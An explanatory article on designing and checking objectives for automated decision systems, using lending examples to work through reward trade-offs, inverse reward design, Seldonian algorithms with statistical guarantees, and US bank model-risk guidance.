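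One argument for a light crash penalty is that a car that still drives badly can learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the car improves. Their review is good evidence that simple checks find serious flaws in published work. It doesn't show that fixing those flaws produces better driving, a question they leave to future research.

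### The same check on a lending objective

Suppose a lending system earns 1 point for each repaid loan and loses 5 for each default, in line with Book B's prices. To discourage it from refusing too many people, the designers also deduct half a point for each refusal. Approving and refusing then score the same when the chance of repayment is (−0.5 + 5) / (1 + 5), or 75%. The system would therefore approve anyone with up to a 25% chance of default, although the lender breaks even at 16.7%. Loans with a 25% chance of default lose an average of $600 each.

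Designers can also apply this check to whole years by comparing a guaranteed profit of $62,400, which is Book B's average, with a gamble between Book C's good year (a $120,000 profit) and its bad year (a $600,000 loss). If p is the probability of a good year, the average profits are equal when p = (62,400 + 600,000) / 720,000, or 92%. A lender that maximises average profit would therefore accept up to an 8% chance of losing $600,000. If its owners would accept no more than 1%, they can reject average profit as the objective without collecting any data.

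### Asking people about trade-offs

The owners' answers can also supply a missing weight. Suppose they consider a guaranteed $62,400 exactly as good as Book C with a 3% chance that the employer fails. If X is the loss they in effect assign to that failure, then

0.97 × $120,000 − 0.03X = $62,400

and X is $1.8 million, three times the cash loss. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which designers express every result in money. For deaths, they could use official figures such as the US Department of Transportation's, which valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

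But people's answers are often inconsistent. The same owners might say that a guaranteed $30,000 is as good as Book C with an 8% chance of failure, which implies that X is only about $1 million. The designer then has to ask more questions or use a range of weights.

Many people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score each one. A designer can fit a scoring function, or reward, to such comparisons, as developers do when they train reward models for language models. Knox and colleagues point out that traditional methods of learning a reward learn only the weights on features chosen in advance, so they cannot add a missing feature. Neural networks could avoid that limitation, but designers have no obvious way to verify a learned reward if they don't already know the right one. Knox and colleagues recommend checking learned rewards in the same way as handwritten ones.

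### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Suppose a loan officer approves applicants with a 10% chance of default and refuses those with a 15% chance. If the officer is weighing gains against losses, the approvals imply that a default counts for less than 9 times as much as a repayment, and the refusals imply that it counts for more than 5.7 times as much.

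Book B's prices imply a ratio of only 5, and designers can't tell from the officer's decisions why the ratios differ. The officer might dislike risk, expect blame for defaults or overestimate how often people default. Even a reward of zero for every outcome fits the decisions, because it makes all decisions equally good. Researchers have to rule out such explanations with extra assumptions. If they assume that the officer is always right, the inferred objective will include the officer's mistakes and prejudices.

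### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that a designer has written. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and they assume only that it works well in the situations the designer had in mind. Their update rule is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w̃ is the written reward and w is one possible version of the true one, expressed as weights on features such as profit. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. φ̃ lists the average features that result from following the written reward in the training setting, so w·φ̃ measures how good those results are if w is correct. β represents the designer's skill at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so that a w which gives high scores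 to everything gains no advantage.

Suppose a designer can tell a lending system to maximise either profit or the number of loans. The designer chooses profit and tests it on borrowers who each work for a different employer. The true aim could be profit, profit without dependence on one employer, or the number of loans, and each is equally likely beforehand. If either of the first two is correct, maximising profit is worth 6 points in the test and maximising loans is worth 4. If the third is correct, maximising profit is worth 4 points and maximising loans is worth 6. With β = 1, the rule gives these results.

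| Possible true aim | Probability before | exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 33% | 0.88 | 47% |
| Profit without dependence on one employer | 33% | 0.88 | 47% |
| Number of loans | 33% | 0.12 | 6% |

The designer's choice is strong evidence against the third aim. It doesn't distinguish between the first two, because they lead to the same decisions when no employer matters. If the system later has to choose between Book B and Book C, it can ask the designer. It can also take the cautious option, which is to compare each book's worst result under the plausible aims and choose the book whose worst result is better. That is Book B if the penalty for dependence is large.

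Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to reach a target. The written reward covered dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the reward literally could drive through the lava, while one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simplest version. Both approaches did worse in a harder version, where a classifier first had to identify each square and could mistake lava for the target.

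The experiment simulated the designer as well as the robot, so it is evidence only that the method can work in a toy problem. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that were good. The method requires the true aim to be among the possibilities considered. For example, if the lender's data do not include employers, no set of weights can penalise dependence on one employer.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having the designer write a separate reward for each training setting, then combining the rewards as evidence of the true aim. The method assumes that the rewards are independent of one another given the true aim. A designer who forgets about employers in every setting would violate that assumption, and the system could become too confident in the repeated mistake.

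### Returning no model without enough evidence

The next approach takes a constraint that people have already chosen and requires statistical evidence that a model satisfies it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

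where D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and g is above zero if the model's behaviour is unacceptable. If δ is 5%, at most one dataset in twenty from the same source should lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable model.

Their algorithms use one part of the data to choose a promising model and the other to test whether it meets the constraint with enough confidence. If the model fails the test, they return "no solution found".

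Suppose a lender requires a default rate of no more than 10% among the people it approves. In a test on 1,000 loans, 85 default, or 8.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, gives a 95% upper limit of 12.4%, so the algorithm returns no model. The usual bell-curve approximation gives 9.95%, so the model passes. To pass using Hoeffding's inequality, the lender would need a test on about 6,700 loans with the same default rate. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used standard statistical tests of both kinds. The 2019 paper calls algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Both calculations assume that the loans default independently, so neither would protect the lender against Book C.

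The 2017 version also shows why more data may not remove the need for a constraint. In a simulated hiring problem, two equally large groups have average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The prediction with the lowest squared error is two-thirds of the résumé score. On average, it underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount, no matter how much data the employer collects.

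Thomas and colleagues then used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian methods kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. In a related task with five definitions of fairness, two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition. The Seldonian methods reliably met all five without a significant loss of accuracy.

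Another experiment used a simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. These direct comparisons are stronger evidence than the toy robot, but the diabetes result comes from a simulator. The methods also cannot prevent a harm that nobody has written a constraint for.

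The guarantee can fail when the population changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an extension that handles a change in the mix of demographic groups. It requires the new proportions, or limits on them, and still returns no model when confidence is too low. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it produces but cannot regulate one that someone else has trained. A lender that buys its credit scores from a vendor would therefore need another way to control them.

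### Checking the objective after lending starts

Some flaws in an objective appear only once a system is making real decisions. A lender can look for them by tracking outcomes it doesn't use in training. If it trains a model on first-year profit, for example, it could track second-year losses, complaints and how many borrowers take out another loan to repay the first. If profit and complaints both rose, that would suggest the objective leaves something out. Once the lender starts training on complaints too, they are no longer an independent check.

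Approving a small random sample of applicants can test a new objective as well as fill in missing repayment records. The lender needs to randomise only the applicants whom the old and new models would treat differently. Suppose the models disagree about 800 people, and the lender approves a random 400 of them on Book B's terms. If about 15% default, the lender can estimate the average profit on such loans to within about $250. That would usually distinguish a group that earns $192 per loan from one that loses $240, but not two groups whose profits differ by $50 per loan.

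The lender should choose review dates before it starts, so that it does not postpone them if early results are good. One natural date is when enough loans have reached the end of the period used to define default. A sharp fall in recoveries or a change in who applies should trigger an earlier review, because either can make the old threshold or target unsuitable.

### What bank supervisors ask about purpose

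US supervisors recommend some of these practices. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other federal bank regulators also adopted, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to begin developing a model with "a clear statement of purpose" and to use that statement when choosing data, methods and tests. If a bank wants to use a model for another purpose, it should consider further analysis and review its controls. This would apply to a lender that built a model to rank applicants and now wants to use its scores to set interest rates.

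The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, in light of the model's objectives and business use. It says independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough influence to get it changed. It also warns that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. The regulators based this advice on supervisory experience and industry feedback, which make it credible as professional practice but don't show how many bad objectives it would catch.

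The guidance is not binding, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for those systems. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a bank could follow all its advice and still use a profitable model that leaves borrowers worse off.
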